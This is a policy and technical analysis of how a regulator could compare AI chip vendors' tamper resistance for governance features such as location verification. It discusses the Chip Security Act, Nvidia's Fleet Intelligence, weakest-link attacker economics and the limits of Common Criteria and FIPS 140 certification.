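# Certifying that AI chips from different vendors resist tampering with governance features equally well

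## What the governance features do and what a regulator would have to compare

AI accelerators are chips for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. The most capable models need many thousands of them and only a few companies can design them, so governments have come to see the chips as a possible means of enforcing rules on AI. The United States already restricts their export to China, but an export licence covers only the sale, and officials have little way of finding out where a chip goes afterwards. Governance features would help with that. These are functions of an AI chip that let an outside party verify or limit its location or use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes several candidates discussed at a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers,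 including a location check, a verifiable report of how much computing a training run used, and a licence without which the chip will not work.

Suppose a rule requires exported chips to prove their location, and two vendors say that theirs can. Both chips hold a secret key, respond to a government server with a signed message, and pass a demonstration. The regulator must decide whether to trust the two claims equally. The demonstrations show only that the chips give true answers when their owners are honest, so the regulator has to compare how hard it is to fake each chip's answer. If faking the first vendor's answer takes a year in a well-equipped laboratory and faking the second's takes a weekend with a soldering iron, smugglers will buy the second vendor's chips.

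In security engineering, assurance means justified confidence that a feature works as claimed against a stated attacker. To establish equivalent assurance, the regulator would need evidence that one vendor's feature is at least as hard for that attacker to defeat as the other's. No public scheme appears to certify this for AI chips.

### From the factory to a signed answer

The chain starts in the factory, where the vendor gives each chip a device key, a secret number that no other chip has. Many designs store it in fuses, tiny links in the silicon that nobody can restore once they are burned. Each device key has a matching public key, which anyone who has it can use to check the chip's signatures but not to produce them. The vendor signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip of a given model.

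When the chip gets power, the root of trust runs first. This small part of the chip holds the device key and checks all the other firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip). Its first instructions are stored in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. They load the next piece of firmware, check the vendor's signature on it, and halt if the signature is wrong. Each piece then checks the next in the same way. Engineers call this signed boot, or secure boot. Without it, an owner could write firmware that reports anything, and the chip would sign the report.

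After a chip has started correctly, it still has to report its identity and firmware to an outside server. As each piece of firmware loads, the root of trust computes a short fingerprint of it. The server then sends a random number, and the chip returns that number and the fingerprints in a statement whose signature traces back to the device key. This signed statement is called an attestation. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old attestation. The server checks the certificate and then the signature, and finally compares the fingerprints with the vendor's list of approved versions.

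For location verification, a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than about 1,000 kilometres away, though an owner may try to pass the challenge on to a chip somewhere else (a relay attack). For metering, the chip counts the computing work it has done and includes the total in the signed statement. The signature guarantees that the total left the chip unaltered, but not that the chip counted correctly.

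These features depend on a few secrets and a small amount of code, which fail in different ways. An attacker who extracts the device key from one chip can imitate that chip from any computer, so the location check will locate that computer instead of the chip. A flaw in the root of trust's first instructions is worse, because it may let an attacker run altered firmware on every chip of that model at little extra cost per chip. Security engineers call this a class break. The vendor cannot repair the chips it has already sold, because those instructions cannot be rewritten. An attacker who steals the vendor's signing key does not need to attack the hardware.

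A regulator would have to compare vendors separately on how hard it is to extract a key, run unapproved firmware, corrupt a counter, and get into the vendor's signing process. For each attack, the regulator also needs to know whether the attacker has to do the work only once or repeat it for every chip. The vendors' ranking could easily differ from one attack to another.

### An attacker who owns the chip

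Most data-centre security protects a machine's owner from outsiders. Because the building has guards and locked cages, a chip designer could reasonably leave it to others to prevent long, unsupervised physical access. Confidential computing, a newer set of techniques that lets a cloud customer check a machine before sending private data to it, also protects the customer from the cloud company's own software. But vendors generally haven't promised protection against elaborate physical attacks.

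A governance feature has to resist tampering by the chip's owner. The owner has the chip on their own premises and can take as long as they like to open the package, probe the board, heat it, or disturb the power supply at chosen moments. An owner of ten thousand chips can also ruin a few dozen while learning how to defeat the feature on the rest, which an intruder in someone else's data centre cannot do.

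The smuggling cases American prosecutors have brought give some idea of how much effort smugglers will make. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* recounts allegations that one group staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reapply labels. This was cheap, low-skill work aimed at inspectors who count boxes. The article also mentions another alleged plot to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $170 million, to China. (That is more than $280,000 each, which suggests whole servers rather than bare chips.) A shipment worth that much would pay for a lot of laboratory time. Hair dryers were enough because the hardware had no protections to defeat, so future smugglers may use more skill than past ones did.

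O'Gara and colleagues want the feature to withstand well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, distinguishes between commercial actors, non-state groups and nation states, and argues that absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong standard. Ansari prefers tamper evidence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors rely on seals that show when someone has interfered with them. This approach depends on inspectors returning to check, so it does little for a chip that has already disappeared into a country they cannot enter.

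Aarne, Fist and Withers drew a related distinction in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They divide the situations by how openly the other side is prepared to cheat:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, owners have little reason to attack the feature, and it mostly has to be accurate and hard to bypass casually.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, owners would cheat if they could do so unnoticed, but they have something to lose if found out, such as future supplies of chips.
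- In an openly adversarial setting, the owner does not care who notices. A state that holds smuggled chips is the obvious example.

Which of two chips is more secure can depend on who is attacking them. One vendor's chip might be fairly easy to open but show permanent damage afterwards, while another's is harder to open but shows no damage. The first may well be safer against a cloud company that expects inspections. Against a state laboratory, visible damage offers no protection, so the second is better. A certificate that calls the two "equally secure" without naming the attacker would be wrong in at least one of these cases.

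### What the vendors have built so far

Much of the chain already exists in commercial products, though vendors built it for other purposes and put it in different places. Nvidia gave its H100, a data-centre GPU announced in 2022, a device key and attestation so that customers could use it for confidential computing. AMD and Intel are best known for attestation in their server processors (SEV-SNP and TDX, respectively). A signature from a server's main processor does not identify the accelerator attached to it unless the accelerator can produce its own signature.

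Google and Amazon have designed their accelerators largely for their own data centres, and both rely heavily on separate security hardware in the server (Titan at Google, Nitro at Amazon). This is sensible for a cloud company that keeps its machines, but it complicates an export rule because a thief can take the accelerator and leave the security hardware behind. A regulator comparing vendors therefore has to decide first whether to test the bare chip, the board or the whole server, since vendors can all truthfully advertise a "hardware root of trust" and mean different pieces of hardware.

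Huawei is a separate case because American export rules give a regulator no practical influence over the design of its Ascend accelerators. Assessing them as thoroughly as other vendors' chips would probably require China's cooperation.

Metering is further behind. Drawing on an analysis by the research organisation RAND, Ansari writes that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic over its data links. Engineers added them for debugging, and firmware interfaces expose them, so Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest of the proposed designs against a hostile owner. The paper classes purpose-built metering as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. It cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would need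 another four years to spread widely enough.

There is demand for such a meter. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, and the figures come from developers. Ansari finds no jurisdiction with an independent technical means of checking them. For now, vendors' meters are only proposals, so a regulator has no working ones to compare.

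For either kind of feature, vendors do not usually publish how much time, equipment and skill a competent team needed to extract a key or run altered firmware, or how many sample chips the team used. A regulator would need this information to compare chips from different vendors.

### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a legal requirement is an American bill, the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in May 2025 with seven cosponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it with little resistance on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. A week before the committee's approval, prosecutors had charged a co-founder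 of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law that Congress almost always passes. In July the Senate version looked set to include it and two other chip bills, according to *Tech* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office. *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reported that the House passed its version that month while the Senate's stalled. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. As of 4 December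 the negotiated text had not appeared.

The bill's wording has loosened over time. The July 2025 draft, in the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), required exported chips to have location verification specifically. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the committee's March 2026 version at length. The fullest later text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the congressman offered for the House defence bill in June.

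| | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Mechanisms that implement location verification | A mechanism that enables reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip | The same |
| How far the duty goes | Techniques feasible at enactment | The same, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, as far as it fits the Commerce Department's own prior recommendations |
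| Deadline for the requirement | One year | One year | One year |
| Reports of tampering | Licence holders must report credible information | The final rule includes a reporting duty | The final rule may include one |

The June text allows four kinds of mechanism. The first is a periodic on-site audit or inventory, and the second is a periodic statement by an American-headquartered company, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips. The third is the timed exchange with a landmark server, and the fourth is anything else that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. Commerce may also require different mechanisms in different regions and from different parties.

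This means the regulator has to compare more than chips. One exporter might satisfy the rule with signed replies from the chip, and another with scheduled visits from an auditor. Rehman points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner could move hardware before the visit. To call the two methods equivalent, the regulator would have to compare the cost of extracting a device key with the cost of filling a warehouse with dummy servers, and the text does not explain how to do that.

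Huizenga's amendment does not direct Commerce to mandate any location mechanism that requires physical changes to hardware or that may hinder the chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. A vendor whose accelerator has a well-protected key could use it, while a vendor without one could comply with software alone, and Commerce would have no instruction from Congress to make that vendor redesign the chip. The first round of compliance would therefore leave existing differences in tamper resistance between vendors largely unchanged.

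In a later assessment, due within two years of enactment and then annually for three more, Commerce would have to look more closely at tampering. It would examine methods of preventing tampering, how susceptible those methods are to tampering, and what it would cost to defeat them at scale. That cost is very close to what a comparison needs, but the bill requires it for each method rather than each vendor's product, and two implementations of one method can differ enormously in strength. The bill also doesn't specify which attacker's costs Commerce should estimate, although it lists updating threat models among the research Commerce could support. If the assessment identifies worthwhile improvements, Commerce may require them up to two years after finishing it, so the stronger mechanisms could arrive about four years after enactment.

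Neither the July 2025 draft nor the June 2026 amendment requires an independent laboratory to test a mechanism, or requires evidence that different vendors' mechanisms are equally hard to defeat. The 2025 draft's long title refers to "standards", but its clauses set none. Commerce would have some room to fill the gap by regulation, for instance by deciding that a mechanism inspires "significant confidence" only after an outside test. Whether it would do so is hard to predict, especially as the amendment also lets it waive requirements that burden American firms too heavily relative to foreign competitors.

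### Fleet Intelligence and the argument over feasibility

Nvidia has announced a tool that could indicate which country its chips are in, ahead of any law requiring one. It introduced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor the performance of their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed the location capability to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

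On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

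Nvidia's requirement that some customers run its software is a real change in practice, but it is weak evidence that the software resists tampering. Nvidia writes the software, sells the chips and chooses which customers must run it, and the reports mention no outside test against an owner who is trying to fool it. The requirement also sets no standard for rival products, so if AMD offered its own tool, Commerce Department officials would have no published criterion for judging whether it was as good.

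Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Faisal reports that Huang acknowledged the smuggling of computers with Nvidia chips into China. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott describes reports of a different evasion, in which Chinese developers remotely use advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A perfect location check would pass those chips because they are at their documented locations. Detecting this remote use requires other evidence, such as customer records or information about what the chips were computing.

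Whether the tracking is feasible remains in dispute, at least in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions by saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

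Foster has a stake in the bill, and a remembered conversation is weak evidence. Still, Nvidia decided two weeks later to impose location checks on overseas customers, which makes it hard to argue that the basic version is "infeasible". The objection that it is "untested" is more serious, because a company can be right that its chips can report their location and still not know how hard it would be for a determined owner to make them report a false one.

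Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which an advanced GPU would need a verified licence before it could connect. Defeating a location check hides a chip that already works, but defeating the licence check would make the chip usable, so an attacker could justify spending far more on it.

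## Theory: when the easiest vendor to defeat sets the strength of the whole regime

A smuggler who wants computing power can often get it from more than one vendor's chips, and can choose the chip whose protection is cheapest to defeat. Stronger protection on the other vendors' chips then makes no difference. British banks had a similar problem when they moved payment cards to chips. Criminals kept cloning the magnetic stripes and withdrew money from cash machines abroad that didn't check the chip.

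Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains it with city walls. If only the total strength of a wall matters, every builder's effort adds to the defence. If attackers climb over at the lowest point, only the lowest stretch counts. If the city has several walls, only the highest one counts. Jack Hirshleifer analysed these three cases in 1983 as ways of providing a public good, and Varian applied them to computer systems.

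Suppose that two vendors each choose how much effort to put into security, and that the probability P of the system working depends on the lower of the two efforts. A vendor that gains b if the system works, and pays k for each unit of effort, expects to end up with

b × P(lower of the two efforts) − k × (own effort)

The vendor will match its rival's effort until one more unit of effort costs as much as it brings in. It won't exceed its rival's effort, because the extra would cost money and leave P unchanged. Without a rule, the best the two can reach is the level that suits the vendor with the lower ratio of benefit to cost. Varian also finds that when participants' costs differ, adding more participants makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the least motivated one sets the level.

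This result is discouraging for AI chips because b could be close to zero. A vendor gets paid for a chip whether or not somebody later smuggles it, and a reputation for weak protection might even bring in customers. A smuggler who picks one vendor's chips also does no direct harm to the other vendors. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* treats that situation as a separate "weakest target" game, in which the attacker hits only the least protected player. But the regulator loses whichever vendor the smuggler picks, so the weakest link is still the right model for the regulator.

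### The attacker's costs

The cost of defeating the governance feature of a vendor v has three parts:

F_v + n_v·c_v + S_v

F_v is the smuggler's one-time cost of developing the attack, including the engineers, the laboratory and the chips ruined in the process. Applying the finished attack to one chip costs c_v, and the smuggler needs n_v chips. S_v is the cost of switching to this vendor, which covers rewriting software, finding suppliers and, if the chip is slow, powering and connecting more of them. The regime is only as strong as the smallest total cost among the vendors on sale.

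The figures in this example are invented. A smuggler wants as much computing power as 50,000 of vendor A's chips provide. Vendor B's chips are half as fast, so the smuggler would need 100,000 of them. Both vendors charge the same per unit of computing power, so the purchase price doesn't affect the choice. An attack on A costs $5 million to develop and $2,000 per chip to apply, compared with $200,000 and $500 for B. The table leaves out switching costs.

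| Illustrative case | Defeating A | Defeating B | Cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $105 million | $50.2 million | B |
| A doubles its cost per chip to $4,000 | $205 million | $50.2 million | B |
| B raises its cost per chip to $1,048 | $105 million | $105 million | Neither |
| Class break in A (cost per chip near zero) | $5 million | $50.2 million | A |
| Class break in B (cost per chip near zero) | $105 million | $0.2 million | B |

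With the starting figures, the smuggler targets B unless switching to it costs at least $54.8 million more than using A. Doubling vendor A's protection would not make the regime stronger. B would match A once each of its chips cost about half as much to defeat as one of A's, because the smuggler needs twice as many B chips.

Breaking a single chip costs about 25 times as much for A as for B, since nearly all of that cost is development. Breaking all the chips in the smuggler's order costs only about twice as much for A. A laboratory that reported how hard it was to break the first chip would rank the two correctly here but greatly overstate the gap.

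The cost per chip should also include chips that the attack destroys. Suppose B's chips erase their keys when somebody opens the package, and one attempt in ten ruins the chip. At an assumed price of $15,000 per chip, an attacker who wanted 100,000 working chips would lose about 11,000 others, worth roughly $167 million. That alone would make A the cheaper target. A fairly crude self-destruct feature might therefore strengthen the regime more than a key store that takes an expert several extra months to understand.

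### When one attack works on every chip

A class break removes the middle term of the formula, so the number of chips and their speed no longer matter. In the example, a class break in A makes A the target even though the attack costs 25 times as much to develop as the one on B.

But this depends on how much computing power the smuggler wants. If A has a class break and B doesn't, defeating A costs a flat $5 million, while defeating B costs $200,000 plus $1,000 for each A chip's worth of computing power. The costs are equal at 4,800 A chips' worth. A smuggler who wants less would attack B and one who wants more would attack A, so the regulator can't say which vendor is weaker without specifying how many chips the attacker wants.

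*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* draws the same distinction for attacks on internet users. Scalable attacks cost almost the same however many people they target, and they reach orders of magnitude more victims than attacks that take work for each person. With chips, the developer of a class break can also sell it to other smugglers, possibly for far less than it cost to develop.

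Physical attacks mostly lack this advantage. Ansari argues that editing or probing thousands of chips individually is economically implausible even for a state, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture that affects a whole production run. If each chip took $100,000 of laboratory work to defeat, defeating 50,000 would cost $5 billion, and few smugglers would try. The low per-chip costs in the example depend on somebody having turned a laboratory attack into a routine job for technicians. Whether that is possible for a given chip probably matters more to the comparison than how long the first attack took.

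### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Two vendors' features can be equivalent in at least four senses, and a regulator could easily establish one and believe it had established another.

A and B may meet the same written requirements. For example, a rule might require chips to sign location challenges with a key in protected hardware without specifying how much protection is enough, and both would comply. The Chip Security Act is looser because it would accept several different mechanisms. Newsroom America calls the signal from the chip itself the toughest of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates timed location checks and on-site inspections as highly effective, remote video inspections as medium, and checks of export documents as low. If a rule let exporters choose freely among these methods, two exporters could both comply even though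 one's method was much easier to cheat than the other's.

A and B may also hold certificates at the same level. A level is normally a threshold. The evaluation laboratory confirms that attacks below a certain difficulty fail, often by scoring the time, skill and equipment they need. One product may barely pass while another passes by a wide margin. If the threshold for extracting a key is $100,000 of work, A and B both get the certificate, and the smuggler still saves $54.8 million by choosing B.

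The third sense is the same measured attack cost, meaning that competent teams have tried to defeat both features and needed about the same resources to develop the attack and to repeat it. This is much better evidence, but it can still mislead. Suppose B redesigns its chip so that an attack costs the same as on A's, $5 million plus $2,000 a chip. B's chips are slower, so the smuggler needs more of them and would have to spend $205 million to defeat them, against $105 million for A's. The smuggler will therefore buy from A and avoid the protection that the regulator made B pay for.

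The regulator ultimately wants each vendor's chips to have the same effect on the regime, so that a given attacker pays at least as much for a given amount of illicit computing power, whichever vendor it chooses. A laboratory can supply F_v and c_v. The regulator has to add the chip's speed, the switching costs and the number of chips a smuggler could obtain, none of which appears on a security certificate.

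### Reasons a smuggler might not choose the weakest vendor

In the model, smugglers can move freely between vendors, but this is only partly true in practice. Much AI software is written for Nvidia's chips and its CUDA programming system, and moving a large training operation to another vendor takes time and scarce engineers. Public figures for the cost are hard to find, but as a rough guess, 100 engineers at $500,000 each for a year would cost $50 million, close to the $54.8 million that would protect B in the example. Software lock-in could therefore outweigh a real difference in security.

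That protection may not last, because once one group has adapted the common tools to B's chips and shared the work, everyone else can switch more easily. It also doesn't apply to smugglers who already use B's chips, since they don't need to switch.

The supply of B's chips may also be limited. Suppose only 20,000 are available to divert. They replace 10,000 of A's and cost $10.2 million to defeat, but the smuggler still needs 40,000 of A's, at $85 million. The total is $95.2 million, only 9% less than using A alone, and running both types together would add further costs. A small vendor with weak chips therefore does little to help a very large smuggling operation, but it helps a small one a lot, since 20,000 of B's chips might be all that a smaller group wants.

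The risk of being caught and punished adds to the cost of tampering. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a check people can evade may still be worth having if it makes evasion more expensive. At an assumed $30,000 for each of A's chips, the smuggler's order is worth $1.5 billion. If getting caught means losing all of it, a difference of less than four percentage points in the chance of detection is enough to outweigh the $54.8 million saved by choosing B. Inspections that catch owners of A's and B's chips equally often would raise the cost of tampering with both and leave B the cheaper target. Inspections change the ranking only if tampering is easier to spot on one vendor's chips, and they do little to deter a state that cheats openly.

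*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) makes a broader objection to weakest-link reasoning. Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many have poor security, and the paper's explanation is that mass attackers need to profit on average. Knowing a dog's name may get an attacker into the occasional bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth. This is a good reason not to assume that somebody will exploit every weak chip. But the argument applies less well to chips, because those of one model are nearly identical, unlike bank customers. A smuggler knows what each chip is worth and can use the same method on all of them.

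Both vendors may also be too weak. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes circuits that stop a chip from working without a valid licence, treats a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion as its main attacker. Such a project could afford to defeat either vendor in the example, so raising B to A's level would increase the project's costs without stopping it. Ansari's test for commercial and non-state attackers is that breaking the rules should cost more than following them, which gives the regulator an absolute target as well as a comparison between vendors.

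### Shared designs and shared flaws

The simplest way to make vendors equivalent would be for them all to use the same root of trust. Ansari notes that earlier proposals recommend open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which outsiders can inspect. Vendors would share the cost of careful review, and the regulator would have less to compare. But a flaw in the shared design could expose every vendor's chips.

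Suppose any one design has a 10% chance of containing a class break. If two vendors share a design, the chance that both are exposed is 10%. If they use independent designs, the chance that both are exposed falls to 1%, but the chance that at least one is exposed rises to 19%. A smuggler who can buy from either vendor needs only one to be exposed, so diversity weakens the regime. With five independent designs, the chance that at least one is exposed is 41%.

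Diversity looks better when smugglers can't switch easily or the weaker chips are scarce, because a flaw then exposes only part of the supply. It also lets regulators suspend exports of a design that fails while customers buy the others. With a single shared design, regulators would have to stop all exports or knowingly let vulnerable chips through.

Diversity is more clearly useful where an attacker has to defeat every design instead of choosing one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests putting several kinds of security block, with different cryptographic algorithms, on the same chip to defend against a backdoor in any one of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a whole verification regime. It describes six largely independent layers, including features on the chip, devices that monitor network traffic, power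 sensors and whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to get past all of them, so the regime could still be strong even if a chip were weak. Some of the external devices could also be fitted to insecure chips already in use. But Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to circumvent the technical layers until much more research is done, so for now the argument supports funding the other layers but does little to justify accepting a weak chip.

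### A common minimum or different requirements

A common minimum makes most sense for class breaks, where the attacker pays to develop an attack once and can then unlock as many chips as it can buy. A slow chip therefore needs as much protection from them as a fast one. Every vendor that supplies many chips should have to show that attacks on the first firmware instructions its chips run, its signing process and any secrets its chips share would cost more than the stated attacker is likely to spend.

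For attacks that require work on each chip, the regulator should set a minimum attack cost per unit of computing power. When the cost of developing the attack is comparatively small, a chip that is twice as fast should cost about twice as much to defeat. A single minimum for every chip would either leave fast chips too cheap to attack or make vendors of slow chips overspend on protection.

Low export volume can justify lighter requirements for a vendor. A vendor that has exported only enough chips for a small cluster can't supply a huge illicit training run, however weak its security. But ten such vendors together might, and a vendor's sales could grow because smugglers have noticed the exemption. The regulator would need to track the total computing power that all exempt vendors have exported over the years, and tighten the rules before that total becomes useful to the kind of attacker it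 is trying to stop.

Varian's analysis also suggests that enforcing a minimum through a standard of due care can produce the right effort in a weakest-link system. A vendor that meets the standard owes nothing after a failure, and one that falls short pays for the damage. Making vendors pay whenever the system fails, however careful they were, doesn't generally produce the right effort. The standard can differ between vendors to account for speed and volume. Vendors would have little reason to exceed it, so if the regulator sets it too low, the whole market will probably settle there.

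## Conformity tests: Common Criteria protection profiles and FIPS 140 validation

Governments already certify the security of hardware, so a regulator comparing AI chips could start from existing methods. Common Criteria, an international standard, covers almost any security product, from smartcards to firewalls. FIPS 140, which the American and Canadian governments run together, covers cryptographic modules, meaning hardware or software that stores keys and uses them to encrypt or sign. Under both schemes, a laboratory checks a product against written requirements, and the product passes or fails. The main problem for AI chips is that the closest existing requirements were written on the assumption that the owner is honest.

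### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

A Common Criteria evaluation usually starts from a protection profile, which sets the same security requirements for every product of one type. A government agency or industry group writes the profile, which lists the threats the product must resist and the conditions evaluators may assume, such as a locked building. The requirements come from the standard's catalogue, where each has a code, such as FPT_PHP.3 for resistance to physical attack.

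The vendor then writes a security target, which states what part of its product the laboratory will evaluate and against which requirements. Profiles leave blanks for the vendor to fill in, and Common Criteria also allows a security target that follows no profile. A buyer therefore learns very little from the words "Common Criteria certified", because two vendors could both have earned them against requirements they wrote themselves.

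The security target also draws a boundary around the evaluated part. Suppose vendor A includes only the small processor that holds the device key, while vendor B includes the whole circuit board. An attack through the board's memory chips would count against B but not against A, even if it worked on both. (Vendors sometimes choose a narrow boundary because it is easier to pass.)

Next, the vendor hires an accredited evaluation laboratory. The evaluators read design documents, repeat some of the vendor's tests, add their own, and look for weaknesses they can exploit. They report to a certification body, often a government agency such as Germany's BSI. The certification body reviews the work, may ask for more, and then issues a certificate with a short public report. The laboratory's full report normally stays confidential, though a regulator would want it most because it describes which attacks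 the evaluators tried and how far they got.

### Assurance levels and attack resistance

Many certificates carry an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level mainly reflects how much evidence the vendor supplies and how closely the laboratory examines it, though buyers tend to read it as a strength rating. At EAL4 the evaluators see source code or circuit designs as well as documents, and at EAL7 the vendor must describe the design in formal mathematics. The evaluation stays within the limits of the security target, so a product can reach a high level even if that target assumes nobody will open the case.

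Attack resistance has its own scale, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 (VAN stands for vulnerability analysis). At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses and test whether any work on the product. At AVA_VAN.2 they add their own analysis of the design documents, and at AVA_VAN.3 they also study the code or circuits. The top two levels require an increasingly methodical search. The product must also resist stronger attackers as the levels rise, from "basic" at the first two to "enhanced-basic", "moderate" and "high" at the next three. Evaluators place an attack on this scale with a points table, which the next section applies to AI chips.

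Each EAL comes with a minimum AVA_VAN level, and a vendor can choose a higher one. A plain EAL5 certificate includes AVA_VAN.4. Many smartcards have only EAL4 but add AVA_VAN.5, which means they were tested against a stronger attacker than a plain EAL5 product.

Passing AVA_VAN.1, the lowest level, is especially weak evidence that a new AI chip resists tampering. If no outside researcher has studied the chip's root of trust, public sources will contain few attacks for the laboratory to try, and the chip may pass largely because it is unfamiliar.

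### Making results from different laboratories comparable

Two laboratories could evaluate the same product at the same level and still try different attacks, because the general evaluation method leaves a lot to their judgement. Certification bodies responded with collaborative protection profiles, which vendors, laboratories and certification bodies from several countries write together. The profiles prescribe the evaluators' activities as well as the requirements for the product.

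American profiles use fixed activities too. The *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026) from NIAP, the certification body that the US National Security Agency runs, requires the evaluator to make at least three attempts to overwrite firmware without using the approved update process. One attempt targets the first firmware to run after start-up, another targets the update mechanism, and another targets firmware that the platform has already checked since it started. The evaluator also produces 12 elliptic-curve public keys, corrupts eight of them in two specified ways, and confirms that the product can tell which are valid.

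Another laboratory could repeat these tests and should get the same results. But a fixed list covers only the attacks its writers thought of, and someone who defeats a chip will probably use a different one. Such profiles also tend to require little open-ended attack testing. sec-certs' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Computing Platform, Version 2.0*, an entry in a database of security certificates, lists AVA_VAN.1 as the only vulnerability-analysis level in NIAP's profile. The tests that are easiest to compare between vendors are therefore the least useful for estimating how difficult an attack would be.

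Mutual recognition also doesn't cover the two levels of testing that matter most against a well-funded owner. More than 30 countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), whose members accept one another's certificates. Since 2014, they have had to do so only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 where a collaborative profile calls for it. EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3, so members don't have to accept each other's results at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

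A smaller group of European countries went further under an agreement called SOG-IS, recognising the highest levels for smartcards and similar devices, and for equipment in protective boxes, such as payment terminals. The EU's own scheme, EUCC, began replacing its members' national schemes in February 2025. EUCC certificates have two levels, "substantial" for AVA_VAN.1 and 2 and "high" for AVA_VAN.3 to 5. Two accelerators could both be certified "high" after tests against attackers of very different strength, so a regulator would have to look up the AVA_VAN number.

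EUCC normally reserves AVA_VAN.4 and 5 for the two product types SOG-IS singled out, because European laboratories have agreed on detailed attack methods for them. A large accelerator doesn't obviously belong to either type, though its root of trust might count as a device similar to a smartcard. There is a precedent in phone chips. In 2022 BSI certified a protection profile for secure subsystems built into larger chips, and it requires AVA_VAN.5.

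### The two nearest profiles

NIAP's platform profile, whose version 2.0 came out in April 2026, covers servers, laptops and similar machines. It counts graphics processing units among a platform's usual components, so a vendor could submit a server with its accelerators inside. Some of its requirements would be useful for governance features. The platform must verify all changeable firmware and accept modifications only through its update mechanism. Evaluators must also look for debug ports, connect probes to them, and try to gain access with a made-up credential.

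The profile requires surprisingly little for the root of trust. The evaluator checks that the vendor has described it and explained how the platform protects it from modification, but NIAP specifies no test. When firmware fails its integrity check, the vendor may let the administrator or user choose the response, and one permitted response is to skip the failed instructions and continue. That option is sensible for a hospital server that has to stay running, but in an exported AI chip it would let the owner overrule the check.

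The physical requirements depend on where the server will be. For a server in a secure data centre, the profile adds no physical protection requirements. For one in a less protected place, the platform has to notify somebody of tampering and resist it, but the vendor specifies which kinds of tampering and which components this covers. The evaluator then tests only those. One vendor might list opening the lid and another might list voltage attacks on the security processor, and both could pass. A certification body might object to a very short list, but the profile sets no minimum.

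NIAP also assumes that administrators are trustworthy and does not expect the platform to withstand a malicious one, but a smuggler who owns the server chooses its administrator. It also assumes that nobody has compromised the manufacturer's root signing key, so a comparison between vendors leaves out their signing processes.

An appendix headed "Equivalency Guidelines" lets a vendor avoid retesting every version or model of one product when the differences don't affect the security functions. It states that products from different vendors "are not equivalent", but this only means that test results for one can't be reused for another. A regulator would need a method for determining whether one vendor's product is weaker than another's, and the appendix doesn't offer one.

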